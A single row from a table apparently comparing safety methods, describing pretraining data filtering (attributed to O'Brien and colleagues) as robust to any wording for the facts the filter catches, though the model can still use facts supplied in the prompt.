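| Leaving data out (O'Brien and colleagues) | The training data | To any wording, for facts the filter catches | Requires a decision before training; the model can still use facts in the prompt |
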